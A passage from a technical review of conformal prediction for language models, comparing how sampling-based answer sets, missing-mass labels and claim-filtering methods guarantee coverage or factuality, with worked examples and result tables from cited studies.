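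The labelling program for X-ray reports also doesn't distinguish left from right. In one example, the method stopped after three reports. The first two failed the test, and the third passed with a quality score about 270 times that of the second. But Quach and colleagues point out that the third report placed a scar in the wrong lung. The tolerated error rate in this example was 70%, so the method only guaranteed finding an admissible report at least 30% of the time.

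Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate never exceeded the target on any task. On TriviaQA, the two likelihood-based confidence scores (the highest quality and the sum) gave sets that were on average less than half the size of those from plain repeated sampling, which keeps every sample and stops after a fixed number.

Much of that reduction probably comes from dropping repeats. A version that still counted samples but rejected duplicates produced sets of similar size, which makes sense for trivia, where a model often repeats the same short answer. Likelihood was more useful for deciding when to stop, as the highest-quality score wasted far fewer samples than the sum or the plain count. On the X-ray reports and summaries, where exact repeats are presumably rarer, plain sampling gave sets of competitive size.

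These averages cover only the error rates that are achievable and not trivial. Suppose a model's first sample is right 60% of the time, and 20 samples contain a right answer 85% of the time. A user who tolerates 40% misses needs only one sample, and no setting can get the miss rate below 15%, so the average set size would cover only values of α between 0.15 and 0.40. This is a fair way to compare scoring rules on one task, but it doesn't help someone who wants 90% coverage. The range also differs between tasks, so their averages are not comparable.

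### When no setting passes

If every setting fails its test, the method returns no thresholds. The user then has to tolerate more errors, allow more samples or find a better model. The failure applies to the whole task, including questions the model would have answered easily.

Sometimes no setting passes because the highest achievable coverage is below the target, or because there are too few calibration questions. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, even a setting with no misses needs at least 29 calibration questions to pass, whereas ordinary conformal prediction needs only 9 to set a finite threshold at the same α.

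A smaller sampling budget narrows the range of achievable error rates by raising its lower end. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, the lowest possible miss rate is 18% with 20 samples, 30% with 10 and 40% with 5. The highest useful value of α stays at 70%, the miss rate of a single sample.

In *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024) ran conformal language modeling 300 times per task, with 600 calibration questions and a 30% error rate. Cutting the maximum number of samples from 20 to 10 raised the share of runs in which no setting passed from 24% to 82% on X-ray reports and from 2% to 21% on news summaries, but only from 0% to 2% on TriviaQA.

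Conformal language modeling can also fail when the model writes enough correct answers. Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, tested GPT-4o-mini on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model wrote a correct answer within 25 samples on about 85% of the problems, so a 15% error rate (α = 0.15) was just achievable. Conformal language modeling found no passing setting until α reached 0.2, and it found one in every run only from 0.25 upwards.

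Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute this gap to the rejection rules, which sometimes discard a correct solution. The test itself must also account for some of the gap, because it can fail settings that meet the target. For example, with 200 test questions, a setting with a true miss rate of 15% would pass at α = 0.2 only about half the time.

Zeng and colleagues tried to adapt the method to MMLU's fixed options and found that it was more likely to return an empty result. They set the similarity between options to zero to reduce this risk, but the method still did not produce valid prediction sets.

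### Fewer checks during calibration

Calibrating conformal language modeling requires judging up to 20 sampled answers for every calibration question. This takes little effort with an automatic test, but a radiologist who spends a minute on each report would need 200 hours to judge 20 reports for each of 600 X-rays.

Kladny and colleagues reduce this number by calibrating in separate steps. The first step sets a rule for when to stop sampling, the second removes answers that are too similar to others, and the third removes low-quality answers. Because each step has only one threshold, ordinary conformal prediction can set it using a separate part of the calibration data.

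The set contains an admissible answer only if each of the three steps keeps one, so the coverage is the product of the three steps' success rates. For a total error rate of 30%, each step can lose the last admissible answer in about 11% of cases, since 0.89³ is roughly 0.70. During calibration, the checker goes through the answers in order and stops at the first admissible one.

The table compares conformal language modeling (first number) with the stepwise method (second number) at α = 0.3. The last column gives the share of calibrations that produced no usable thresholds.

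| Task | Checks per calibration question | Average set size | Failed calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reports | 20 → 4.2 | 14.4 → 7.4 | 24% → 20% |
| News summaries | 20 → 3.5 | 6.7 → 3.7 | 2% → 6% |
| TriviaQA | 6.6 → 2.9 | 2.0 → 1.2 | 0% → 0% |

On X-ray reports, the stepwise method needs 21% as many checks, which would reduce the radiologist's 200 hours to about 42. The experiments used only automatic checks.

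The comparison of set sizes is less even because the two methods have different guarantees. The stepwise method guarantees coverage on average over calibration draws, while conformal language modeling guarantees coverage of 1 − α with confidence 1 − δ. To compare them, Kladny and colleagues use the fact that the second guarantee implies average coverage of at least (1 − α)(1 − δ). At 95% confidence, conformal language modeling therefore has to reach almost 74% coverage to guarantee an average of 70%. They chose the most favourable combination of α and δ, but conformal language modeling still had to meet a stricter standard, which probably explains part of the difference in set size. It sometimes had the smaller sets when its stopping rule used the highest quality score.

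*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) keeps the 95% confidence for the first step. It finds the smallest number of samples at which an upper confidence limit on the miss rate is below α, and abstains if even the maximum number is too few. The search needs no correction for multiple tests, because an extra sample never removes an answer. A second threshold then filters out doubtful answers, but adds an error rate β. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, filtering reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

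They also claim 95% confidence that the miss rate stays within the combined limit, 14.5% here. However, the filtering step relies on a theorem that holds only on average over calibration draws. The measured miss rate averaged 13.2%, with a reported spread of 1.6 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, roughly one split in five exceeded the limit.

### Predicting how many samples a question needs

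Drawing the same number of samples for every question wastes samples when difficulty varies. In the example with easy and hard questions, 90% coverage took 32 samples per question. If we could tell the two kinds apart, we could draw 5 for each easy question and 34 for each hard one, an average of 19.5. *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies the same problem for continuous outputs such as taxi routes, and names three methods that adapt the number of samples for text. One is conformal language modeling, which adapts the number by examining the answers as they arrive.

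The second, by Shahrokhi and colleagues, predicts the number before the model has written anything:

1. For each calibration question, they sample until the first right answer and record how many samples it took. If 25 samples contain none, they record 26.
2. A small predictor, trained on other questions, estimates from the prompt alone the chance p that one sample is right.
3. The formula ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up, gives a first estimate of the samples needed.
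4. Ordinary conformal calibration finds how far these estimates tend to fall short, and adds that number to the estimate for every new question.
5. The model writes that many answers, or abstains if the number is above 25.

With α = 0.1 and a correction of 4, a question with an estimated chance of 0.3 gets 7 + 4 = 11 samples. One with a chance of 0.1 would need 22 + 4 = 26, so the method abstains on it. Abstaining on individual questions is a clear advantage over abstaining on all of them or none. The number of samples is also known in advance, so the model can generate them in parallel.

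When the method abstains, it formally returns all possible texts, so every abstention counts as a success under the coverage guarantee. If it abstains on 40% of questions at α = 0.1, its sets for the other 60% could miss the right answer up to 17% of the time.

Shahrokhi and colleagues therefore also measured the share of all questions that received a set containing a correct answer. At an error rate of about 10%, this share was at least 45% for the prediction method on MATH, TriviaQA and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Conformal language modeling returned no sets on MATH at that error rate. From about α = 0.3, where abstentions were rare, the two methods returned sets of similar size. The prediction method also needed fewer samples over most of the range, especially on MATH. It did less well on a programming task that had only 150 questions for training the predictor.

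The third method, from *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, stops sampling when another sample is unlikely to reveal a new answer. If the sampled answers aren't enough to reach the coverage target, it adds its label for unwritten answers to the set. On GSM8K with a 95% coverage target, 16% of its sets needed this label, compared with 61% for the stepwise method and 70% for conformal language modeling. All three methods used about the same average number of samples.

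That test used only 150 calibration questions. For a target error rate of 5%, a binomial test at δ = 0.05 then allows at most two misses, so conformal language modeling would often have failed even with a model that could answer nearly every question.

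## How often sampling misses the right answer, and what can then be guaranteed

The methods below all select from a pool of sampled answers, so the coverage ceiling applies to each of them. They differ mainly in how they handle calibration questions for which no sampled answer passes the correctness test.

### Assuming that a correct sample exists

*ConU* (2024) scores each sampled answer by how often its meaning comes up and how well it agrees with the other samples. For each calibration question, it takes the score of a sample that matches the reference answer, then sets the threshold in the usual way. Azizi points out that this requires a correct sample for every calibration question and assumes one for every new question. A user can meet the first condition by discarding calibration questions with no correct sample, which is how *MiRD* describes the method. New questions can't be checked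 this way because their correct answers are unknown.

Azizi proves that the sets cover at least 1 − α of the questions that have a correct sample. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, where 36.7% of questions have one, a 90% guarantee would mean only about 33% coverage over all questions. Someone asking a single question can't tell whether the guarantee applies to it.

ConU met its coverage targets in tests with seven models on four open-ended question datasets, even when the allowed error rate was 5% or 1%. This is plausible only if the tests left out questions without a correct sample or used a lenient judge. With a stricter judge, *MiRD* found that LLaMA-3.1-8B had no correct answer among 20 samples on 10.7% of TriviaQA questions, so no rule for selecting among those samples could reach 99% coverage.

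A 2025 successor, SConU ("selective conformal uncertainty"), also calibrates the number of samples. According to MiRD, it assumes that if a number of samples is enough to include a correct one for every calibration question, it is enough for every new question too. This is nearly true if such a number exists. If the user draws as many samples as the hardest of n calibration questions needed, then by the usual rank argument a new question needs more with probability at most 1/(n+1), or about 0.1% for 1,000 questions. But on hard collections such as SimpleQA, there may be no practical number of samples that is enough for every calibration question.

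### A minimum error rate

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, keep the failed calibration questions and use them to work out which error rates are out of reach. They define the minimum achievable risk level as

α_min = (calibration questions with no correct sample)/(n+1).

In the earlier example, 15 of 100 calibration questions had no correct sample, so α_min is 15/101, or 14.9%. If the user asks for a target α below this, the method rejects it for the whole task, much as Learn Then Test does when no setting passes.

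For higher targets, a technique called conformal risk control sets the threshold. It extends conformal prediction from misses to any bounded loss that cannot grow when the sets get larger. Here the loss is simply 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The method looks for the strictest threshold at which the number of missed calibration questions, m, satisfies

(m+1)/(n+1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the new question is also a miss. With a hit-or-miss loss, this rule gives the same threshold as ordinary conformal prediction that assigns the worst possible score to every failed question. It adds only a check on whether the target is achievable.

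That check is slightly too lenient. In the example, even sets containing all the samples miss the right answer to 15 calibration questions, so the rule can't work for any α below 16/101, or 15.8%. But the theorem states a coverage guarantee for α from 14.9% upwards. At α = 0.15, the rule allows at most 14 misses, which no threshold can achieve. The stated minimum should therefore be higher by 1/(n+1). The experiments used about 2,000 calibration questions per collection, so the difference there is only 0.05 percentage points.

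The larger problem is that α_min is an estimate. Suppose the model has no correct sample on 16% of all questions and the user asks for a 15% error rate, which is impossible. In about 35% of random draws of 100 calibration questions, at most 14 would have no correct sample, and the method would accept the target even though the true miss rate would be at least 16%. SAFER protects better against this by using an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. With 2,000 calibration questions, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, so targets within a point or two of the minimum warrant caution.

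Li and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, drawing 20 samples per question. They used six collections of 4,000 questions each, including the medical exams MedQA and MedMCQA, which were converted to open questions. An answer counted as correct if a sentence-similarity model scored it high enough against the reference, with a default threshold of 0.7. Across the models and collections, coverage typically missed targets below the minimum and met or closely tracked those above it.

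The theory predicts coverage at target error rates above the minimum, so the results about the minimum itself are more informative. The minimum error rate fell as the number of samples grew, but by less each time, and rose when the judge became stricter. Changing the score that ranks the answers hardly affected coverage but changed the size of the sets. On TriviaQA, calibrating on 10% of the questions instead of 50% gave similar results.

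### Predicting which questions the model can answer

A single minimum for a whole collection is unhelpful if the model can answer some kinds of questions much better than others. Azizi tries to identify a group of questions with a higher ceiling before the model writes any answers:

1. On a separate set of questions, record whether the 50 samples for each one include a correct answer.
2. Train a classifier to predict this from the question alone. It uses an embedding of the question and simple features such as its length, its first word and whether it mentions a year.
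3. Compute the threshold only from calibration questions that the classifier selects, and apply it to new questions that the classifier selects.

Let ρ be the share of selected questions that have no correct sample after all. Azizi proves that

1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage among the selected questions ≤ 1 − ρ.

Coverage within the group is at most 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of selected questions with no correct sample. It is at least 1 − α − ρ, because the score is at or below the threshold at least 1 − α of the time by the rank argument, but up to a share ρ of the selected questions may pass the threshold without having a correct sample. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.15, coverage is between 75% and 85%, so the 90% the user asked for is impossible in this group.

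Coverage is likely to be near the upper bound when ρ is larger than α, because the threshold tends to include every sampled answer. When Azizi calibrated on all questions, 97.7% of the sets contained every distinct answer the model had written, so coverage often equalled the upper bound.

The next table shows how well the classifier worked, averaged over five models and six collections. A higher cut-off means the classifier has to be more confident before it selects a question.

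| Classifier cut-off | Questions selected | No correct sample (ρ) | Coverage bounds at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 32.9% | 57.1% to 67.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.8% | 26.5% | 63.5% to 73.5% |
| 0.7 | 19.2% | 16.1% | 73.9% to 83.9% |

Even the strictest cut-off, which rejects four-fifths of the questions, leaves 90% coverage out of reach.

In Azizi's main experiment, mean coverage was 0.74 in the selected group, compared with 0.65 over all questions. As Azizi notes, these figures describe different sets of questions. The method leaves out harder questions and does not improve coverage of the rest. The 0.74 also somewhat overstates the method's performance, because it averages only the 78 of 120 evaluations in which the classifier was usable and did noticeably better than chance on the calibration questions. On PopQA, a collection of questions about people and things of varying fame, 19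 of 20 evaluations fell short of the 90% target even after allowing for sampling error.

Better information about the questions would lower ρ. When Azizi gave a simpler classifier PopQA's own measure of how well known each subject is, ρ fell from 29.0% to 24.3%. But a user would rarely have such a measure for a new question.

### Estimating the probability of unseen answers

The samples themselves may show whether an answer is missing. If ten samples give ten different answers, the eleventh will probably be new. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) build on this idea. They estimate the *missing mass*, the total probability of answers that have not come up yet, with a classical formula known as the Good–Turing estimator:

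missing mass ≈ N₁/t,

where t is the number of samples and N₁ the number of answers that came up exactly once. Suppose 20 samples contain one answer 12 times, another 4 times and four others once each. The estimated missing mass is then 4/20, or 20%.

They also estimate how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass:

reduction ≈ 2N₂/t²,

where N₂ is the number of answers that came up exactly twice. With three such answers in 20 samples, the next sample should reduce the missing mass by about 1.5 percentage points. The method keeps sampling until this estimate falls below a cut-off, which the user sets to keep the average number of samples within a budget. The formula always gives zero after the first sample, because nothing can have come up twice yet, so in practice the method needs a minimum number of samples.

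Each sampled answer gets a score of one minus its estimated probability. The label for all unsampled answers gets a score of two minus the estimated missing mass, so it enters a set only when the threshold is above 1. In the example with 15 failures among 100 calibration questions, the threshold at α = 0.1 is the 91st smallest score. The 85 questions where sampling succeeded score at most 1, so the threshold is the sixth smallest score among the failures. If that score is 1.7, the label enters the set for every question with an estimated missing mass of at least 30%.

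The label makes the guarantee hold for any α and any sampling budget, but the drawback is the number of sets that need it. The table shows this for LLaMA-3-8B on two reasoning tasks, identifying a shape from drawing commands and working out a date.

| Target coverage | Shapes: sets with the label | Dates: sets with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 7% | 6% |
| 70% | 20% | 25% |
| 80% | 52% | 47% |
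| 90% | 76% | 72% |

For GSM8K, where the model was more accurate, no sets needed the label at 90% coverage, but 48% did at 97%.

Sets with the label never miss, so all the misses fall on the other sets. At 90% coverage on the shapes task, 24% of the sets had no label and 10% of all sets missed the correct answer, so about 42% of the sets without the label were wrong. At 60% coverage, only 7% of the sets had the label, and about 42% of the sets without it were again wrong. Adding the label to ten times as many sets had not made the sets without it more reliable. This suggests that the missing mass was a poor guide to which questions had failed, although the two tests may have used different sampling budgets.

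One likely reason is that models repeat their mistakes. If all 20 samples give the same wrong answer, no answer has appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. Noorani and colleagues derive their rules by assuming that the model produces each answer with its true probability. The coverage guarantee holds without this assumption, but how useful the label is depends on it.

Azizi tested the Good–Turing estimator on 29 combinations of models and collections, with 50 samples per question. It separated questions with a correct sample from those without one hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55. A detector that was trained on failures in the other combinations and could also examine the samples reached 0.78. To meet a 90% target, the calibration rule of Noorani and colleagues put the label on 85% of the sets, while Azizi's detector put it on 46%. The comparison somewhat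 favours Azizi's method, because fixing the number of samples leaves out adaptive sampling, which is half of the other method. With Azizi's detector, about 14% of the sets without the label still missed the correct answer.

### Dividing the risk between sampling and selection

*MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets one limit on how often sampling produces no correct answer and another on how often selection drops every correct answer that was sampled. If the first happens on a share f of all questions and the second on a share s of the remaining questions, the coverage ceiling formula gives a total miss rate of f + (1 − f)s.

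If k of the n calibration questions have no correct sample, the upper bound on f, the probability that sampling misses the right answer, is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 15 failures among 100 questions, the bound is 16/101, or 15.8%, the same figure that the calibration rule of Li and colleagues requires. This bound holds on average over draws of the calibration set. A user who wanted 95% confidence from a single draw would have to allow for a failure rate of about 22%.

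To limit s, MiRD needs a score for every calibration question, including those with no correct sample. It therefore scores the reference answer itself, by one minus the share of samples with the same meaning. If no sample has that meaning, the score is 1, the worst possible. The ordinary conformal threshold then keeps s at or below α, and the total miss rate is at most

α + (1 − α)f.

With α = 0.1 and f = 15.8%, this is 24.2%, so the sets cover at least 75.8% of questions.

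This bound is looser than necessary because it counts some failures twice. The failed calibration questions already have the worst score, so they raise the threshold. In the example they raise it to 1, so the total miss rate is just f, or 15.8%. If only 5% of questions failed, the formula would give 14.5%, but by the rank argument, the total would stay at 10%, as long as the reference answer scores the same as the best correct sample.

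The proof for s also assumes that the calibration scores are exchangeable with the score of a new question that has a correct sample. This can't be strictly true when some calibration scores are 1, because a question with a correct sample always scores below 1. Hu and colleagues give a second argument that avoids the problem. Adding worst scores can only raise the threshold, so MiRD's sets contain everything in ConU's sets, which are already valid for questions with a correct sample.

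The tests covered eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA, and fewer models on two other datasets. The total miss rate stayed below the bound throughout. The bound on f was very close to the measured value. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with 20 samples, it was 7.60%, and the measured value was 7.57%. This closeness is expected, because averaging over 500 random splits makes the failure rates in the two halves almost equal, and the bound adds only about 1/(n+1).

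At the same α, MiRD dropped correct answers less often than ConU and produced larger sets, as expected from the higher threshold. With Vicuna-7B, MiRD's set sizes also differed more between easy and hard questions, so they were a better indicator of difficulty.

### Comparing the four guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | For which questions | Samples per question in the tests | Judge of correctness |
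|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Coverage of 1 − α, if α is high enough | All | 20 | Sentence similarity of at least 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 |
| Azizi | Coverage between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ | Those the classifier selects | 50, over five rewordings | Word overlap and similarity in meaning |
| Noorani and colleagues | A correct answer or the label in a share 1 − α of sets | All | 7 to 30 on average in the main tests | Exact match |
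| *MiRD* | A miss rate of at most α + (1 − α)f | All | Mostly 5 to 20 | Sentence similarity or entailment |

Suppose a model has no correct sample on 40% of questions and the user wants 90% coverage. Li and colleagues' method rejects the target. MiRD accepts α = 0.1 but guarantees only that at most 46% of sets will miss the right answer. Noorani and colleagues' method provides 90% coverage, but at least 30% of its sets must include the label. Azizi's classifier may find a group of questions where higher coverage is possible, but the user gets no guarantee for the rest.

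For a company that can send questions to an expert, the label is probably the most useful of these outcomes, because it at least marks individual questions for review. Azizi's classifier takes the least computation to reject a question, since it runs before the model has written anything. A team still choosing a model mainly needs the minimum error rate, which requires only counting failures on the calibration questions.

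### What more samples and stronger models can repair

*MiRD* measured how the failure rate depends on the number of samples, the model and the judge. For two LLaMA-3.1 models, the table shows the share of TriviaQA questions for which no sample was correct. "Entailment" means that a second model found that the answer and the reference did not contradict each other and that at least one implied the other.

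| Model and judge | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, similarity of at least 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 8B, similarity of at least 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 8B, similarity of at least 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| 8B, entailment | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| 70B, entailment | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

Under the entailment test, the larger model failed less often with 5 samples than the smaller one did with 20. More samples help when the model gives the correct answer some probability but rarely generates it, and do little when that probability is close to zero.

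Azizi found the same diminishing returns. Going from 5 to 50 samples raised the ceiling by 3.0 to 13.8 percentage points in the 26 combinations of models and collections where the ceiling was below 90% with 5 samples. The first five extra samples added 2.2 points on average, but by the end each additional five added only 0.3. The highest ceiling on PopQA with 50 samples was 57.2%.

Larger models also had higher ceilings, but the gain was small on the hardest collections. The next table gives the ceiling and measured coverage for two larger Qwen models, with a 90% target. Coverage is sometimes slightly above the ceiling because Azizi measured the ceilings on all questions and the coverage on the test questions only.

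| Questions | Qwen3-14B: ceiling, coverage | Qwen3-32B: ceiling, coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 91.8%, 91.0% | 96.1%, 96.2% |
| TriviaQA | 84.0%, 82.2% | 87.3%, 85.8% |
| AmbigQA | 73.0%, 70.0% | 80.5%, 81.7% |
| OpenNQ | 69.0%, 68.6% | 74.0%, 74.4% |
| PopQA | 55.0%, 54.2% | 57.6%, 56.3% |
| SimpleQA | 37.0%, 36.5% | 40.6%, 39.0% |

In a separate comparison with equal numbers of samples, the ceiling across all questions rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large. The strongest current models are far larger and presumably have higher ceilings, but a user has to measure the ceiling for each model and each kind of question.

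Azizi also tried passing doubtful questions to a larger model. On SimpleQA, the calibrated policy never passed any on. On PopQA, using Qwen3-32B produced a set containing a correct answer for at most 1.3% of the questions that would otherwise have received the abstention label. The models tend to fail on the same questions. For pairs of the three smaller models, either both or neither produced a correct sample on about 81% of questions.

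If the model lacks a fact, giving it a document that contains the answer is likely to help more than further sampling, but the samples can still miss the right answer. On CoQA, where the prompt includes a passage to answer from, *MiRD* found a noticeable failure rate for several models, even with the larger sampling budgets.

Neither more samples nor a stronger model can correct a faulty judge, and the choice of judge can matter more than both. In the MiRD table, the failure rate for the same 20 samples from the 8B model ranges from 0.4% to 10.7% depending on the judge. A user could ask for 99% coverage with the most lenient judge and the tests would confirm it, but even 90% would be unattainable with the strictest.

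Azizi reports that replacing the model that measures similarity in meaning, while keeping the same cut-offs, raised the measured ceiling for Qwen3-8B on PopQA from 53.6% to 76.2% with one alternative and to 100% with another. The second alternative rated nearly all texts as similar, so it merged all the sampled answers to a question into one group and accepted that group as correct. Measured coverage was 100% with one answer per set, although Qwen3-8B had written no new answers.

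## Guaranteeing claims or silence instead of a set of answers

The sampling methods above return several whole answers and work only if at least one of them is right. Other methods return a single answer with the statements most likely to be false removed, or decline to answer.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Quach and colleagues proposed an early version of this in 2023, as an addition to their sampling method. A program splits every sampled report into sentences, gives each sentence a confidence score and keeps those that reach a threshold. Learn Then Test sets the threshold so that, with 95% confidence, all the kept sentences are correct for at least a fraction 1 − α of new questions.

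The test of correctness was loose. A sentence counted as correct if its word overlap (ROUGE-L) with some sentence in the reference was at least 0.4. "The heart is enlarged" and "The heart is not enlarged" have an overlap of 0.89, so a sentence could count as correct while stating the opposite of the reference.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, turned claim filtering into a method of its own, called conformal factuality:

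1. GPT-4 writes an answer and then splits it into short, separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score, for example by counting how many of five further answers to the same question support it.
3. The method deletes every claim that does not score above a calibrated threshold.
4. GPT-4 merges the remaining claims into a text.

For calibration, people mark every claim in n answers as supported or unsupported. Each answer's score is the highest confidence given to any of its unsupported claims, so a threshold at that level removes all of them. The method uses the k-th smallest of these n scores as its threshold, with the same k as for multiple-choice questions.

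Suppose a model writes five claims about Marie Curie.

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.97 | Yes |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.94 | Yes |
| She co-discovered polonium | 0.81 | Yes |
| She was born in 1869 | 0.72 | No (1867) |
| She died in France | 0.55 | Yes |

Suppose also that there are nine calibration answers. Two contain no false claim, so they get the lowest possible score. The highest-scoring false claims in the other seven have confidences of 0.20, 0.35, 0.48, 0.60, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.92. With α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.78, and the first three claims remain. With α = 0.1, it is 0.92, and only two remain. With α = 0.3, it is 0.70, so the wrong birth year stays and the answer counts as an error. The true claim about France is removed in all three cases because the model gave it lower confidence than the false one.

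By the usual rank argument, there is a probability of at least 1 − α that no false claim in a new answer scores above the threshold.

### Why the target is always within reach

An empty answer contains no false claim, so a high enough threshold makes any answer valid. Claim filtering therefore has no coverage ceiling. With only the nine answers above and α = 0.05, the threshold would be infinite and the method would delete every claim. On a multiple-choice exam, the same shortage of data would produce a set containing every option.

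Mohri and Hashimoto explain the connection by treating a text as the set of all statements that imply it. The set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes the more specific "Lincoln was born on Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky". Removing details enlarges this set, just as adding options enlarges a multiple-choice set, and an empty answer corresponds to the set of all possible statements. But the reader of a filtered answer sees only a vaguer text or nothing, instead of a list of options.

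A model with no relevant knowledge can meet any correctness target by making no claims, so we need to know how much content remains in the answers to judge the method.

### How much content survives

Removing every error from a long answer is hard because each claim adds to the risk of error, as each step does in a robot's task.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three collections. On short biographies, only about a quarter of the original answers were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain and removed only about a tenth of the claims. With 25 calibration answers per split, the measured share had a standard deviation of about 9 points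 across splits.

Stricter targets and weaker scores leave far fewer claims in the answers. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered answers that two models wrote after searching Wikipedia in several steps. At a 95% target, only 4% to 31% of the claims survived, depending on the model and the questions, and 10% to 51% of the answers had any content left.

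A month later, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) let the model decide when to search again and included the newer GPT-6 Luna. The table shows the results at the 95% target. The last column is the product of the second and fourth, and approximates the share of all questions that got an answer with some content and no unsupported claim.

| Model and questions | Answers with content | Claims kept | Fully supported, if any content | Useful and fully supported |
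|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% | 57% |

Without filtering, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions were fully supported and 35% contained an unsupported claim. With filtering, 15% of the outputs were supported, 2% contained an unsupported claim, and 83% were empty. About 98% of the filtered outputs satisfied the guarantee, because empty outputs count as satisfying it.

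These losses are probably larger than necessary. With 30 calibration questions, a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest of the 30 scores, so a single confident false claim determines it. The confidence score is also crude. It multiplies how closely a passage matches the search query by how closely the claim matches the passage, and a claim with a wrong date can match a passage almost as closely as a correct one.

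### Splitting and judging the claims

How a program splits an answer into claims affects which parts are kept. If "She was born in Warsaw in 1869" is one claim, the wrong year makes the whole claim false, and removing it also removes the correct birthplace. Splitting the sentence into two claims lets the program keep the birthplace. Merging the remaining claims into a final answer can also introduce errors, and Mohri and Hashimoto have to assume that this step neither adds nor removes a claim. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a single small model, GPT-5 nano, splits the answers, labels the claims and merges those that remain.

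As with sampled answers, the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier work by paid crowd workers. In both studies by Rehman and Yeh, the model that wrote the answers also judged them. It could repeat a mistake when judging and mark a false claim as supported, which would make the measured results look better than the true ones.

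Claims can also depend on one another. In an example from Mohri and Hashimoto, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got one wrong. The filter removed that step and left a correct but unfinished sum. If a later step had used the wrong value, removing only the earlier step would have left the later one without a basis. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) calls the original score independent because it checks each claim separately.

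A simple remedy for errors in step-by-step reasoning is to keep only the opening steps. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) give every step a risk score and cut the reasoning before the first step whose score exceeds a calibrated threshold. The part they keep contains an error with probability at most α, and if no threshold qualifies, they keep nothing. In one example, a model counting trading cards fails to subtract eight lost cards in its third step. The method keeps the first two steps, and a second attempt that continues from them gives the right answer.

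At α = 0.05, the method kept 81.6% of the steps on GSM8K, compared with 77.9% for a rule that accepts or rejects the reasoning as a whole. The confidence intervals overlap, so this advantage is uncertain.

### Adapting the filter to the question

The guarantee for claims holds on average over questions, like the one for multiple-choice sets. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) tested it on GPT-3.5's biographies of 8,516 people. Even after filtering, biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers were less reliable.

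They let the threshold depend on features of the question, such as its topic. If the features are a fixed list of topics, the guarantee holds within each topic. They also trained a weighted combination of four confidence scores to keep as many claims as possible, which raised the average share kept from 24% to 39% on medical questions with a 90% target.

Their other change is to let the error rate vary by question. For each question, the system estimates the α that would keep about 70% of the claims, filters at that level and shows the reader the resulting probability, 1 − α. Filtering GPT-3.5's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine removed nearly all of its content at the 90% level but kept almost all of it at 63%. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured ones.

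This is more informative than an empty answer with a 90% guarantee, but a reader of the shingles answer has to accept a 37% chance that it contains an unsupported claim. For the biographies, where the confidence scores were weaker, Cherian and colleagues relaxed the guarantee further by allowing up to three false claims per text.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, adapt the threshold to each question without a list of topics. A small neural network takes a numerical representation of the question and predicts how much uncertainty is safe for it. The method divides each claim's uncertainty by this prediction and calibrates a single threshold for the ratio on separate questions. For example, if that threshold is 0.9, the method keeps a claim with an uncertainty of 0.3 when the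 network predicts a safe level of 0.6 (a ratio of 0.5) but removes it when the network predicts 0.2 (a ratio of 1.5).

They tested the method on eight kinds of text, such as biographies and descriptions of landmarks, with a target of 80% error-free outputs. The table shows how far the actual share was from 80%, averaged over the eight kinds.

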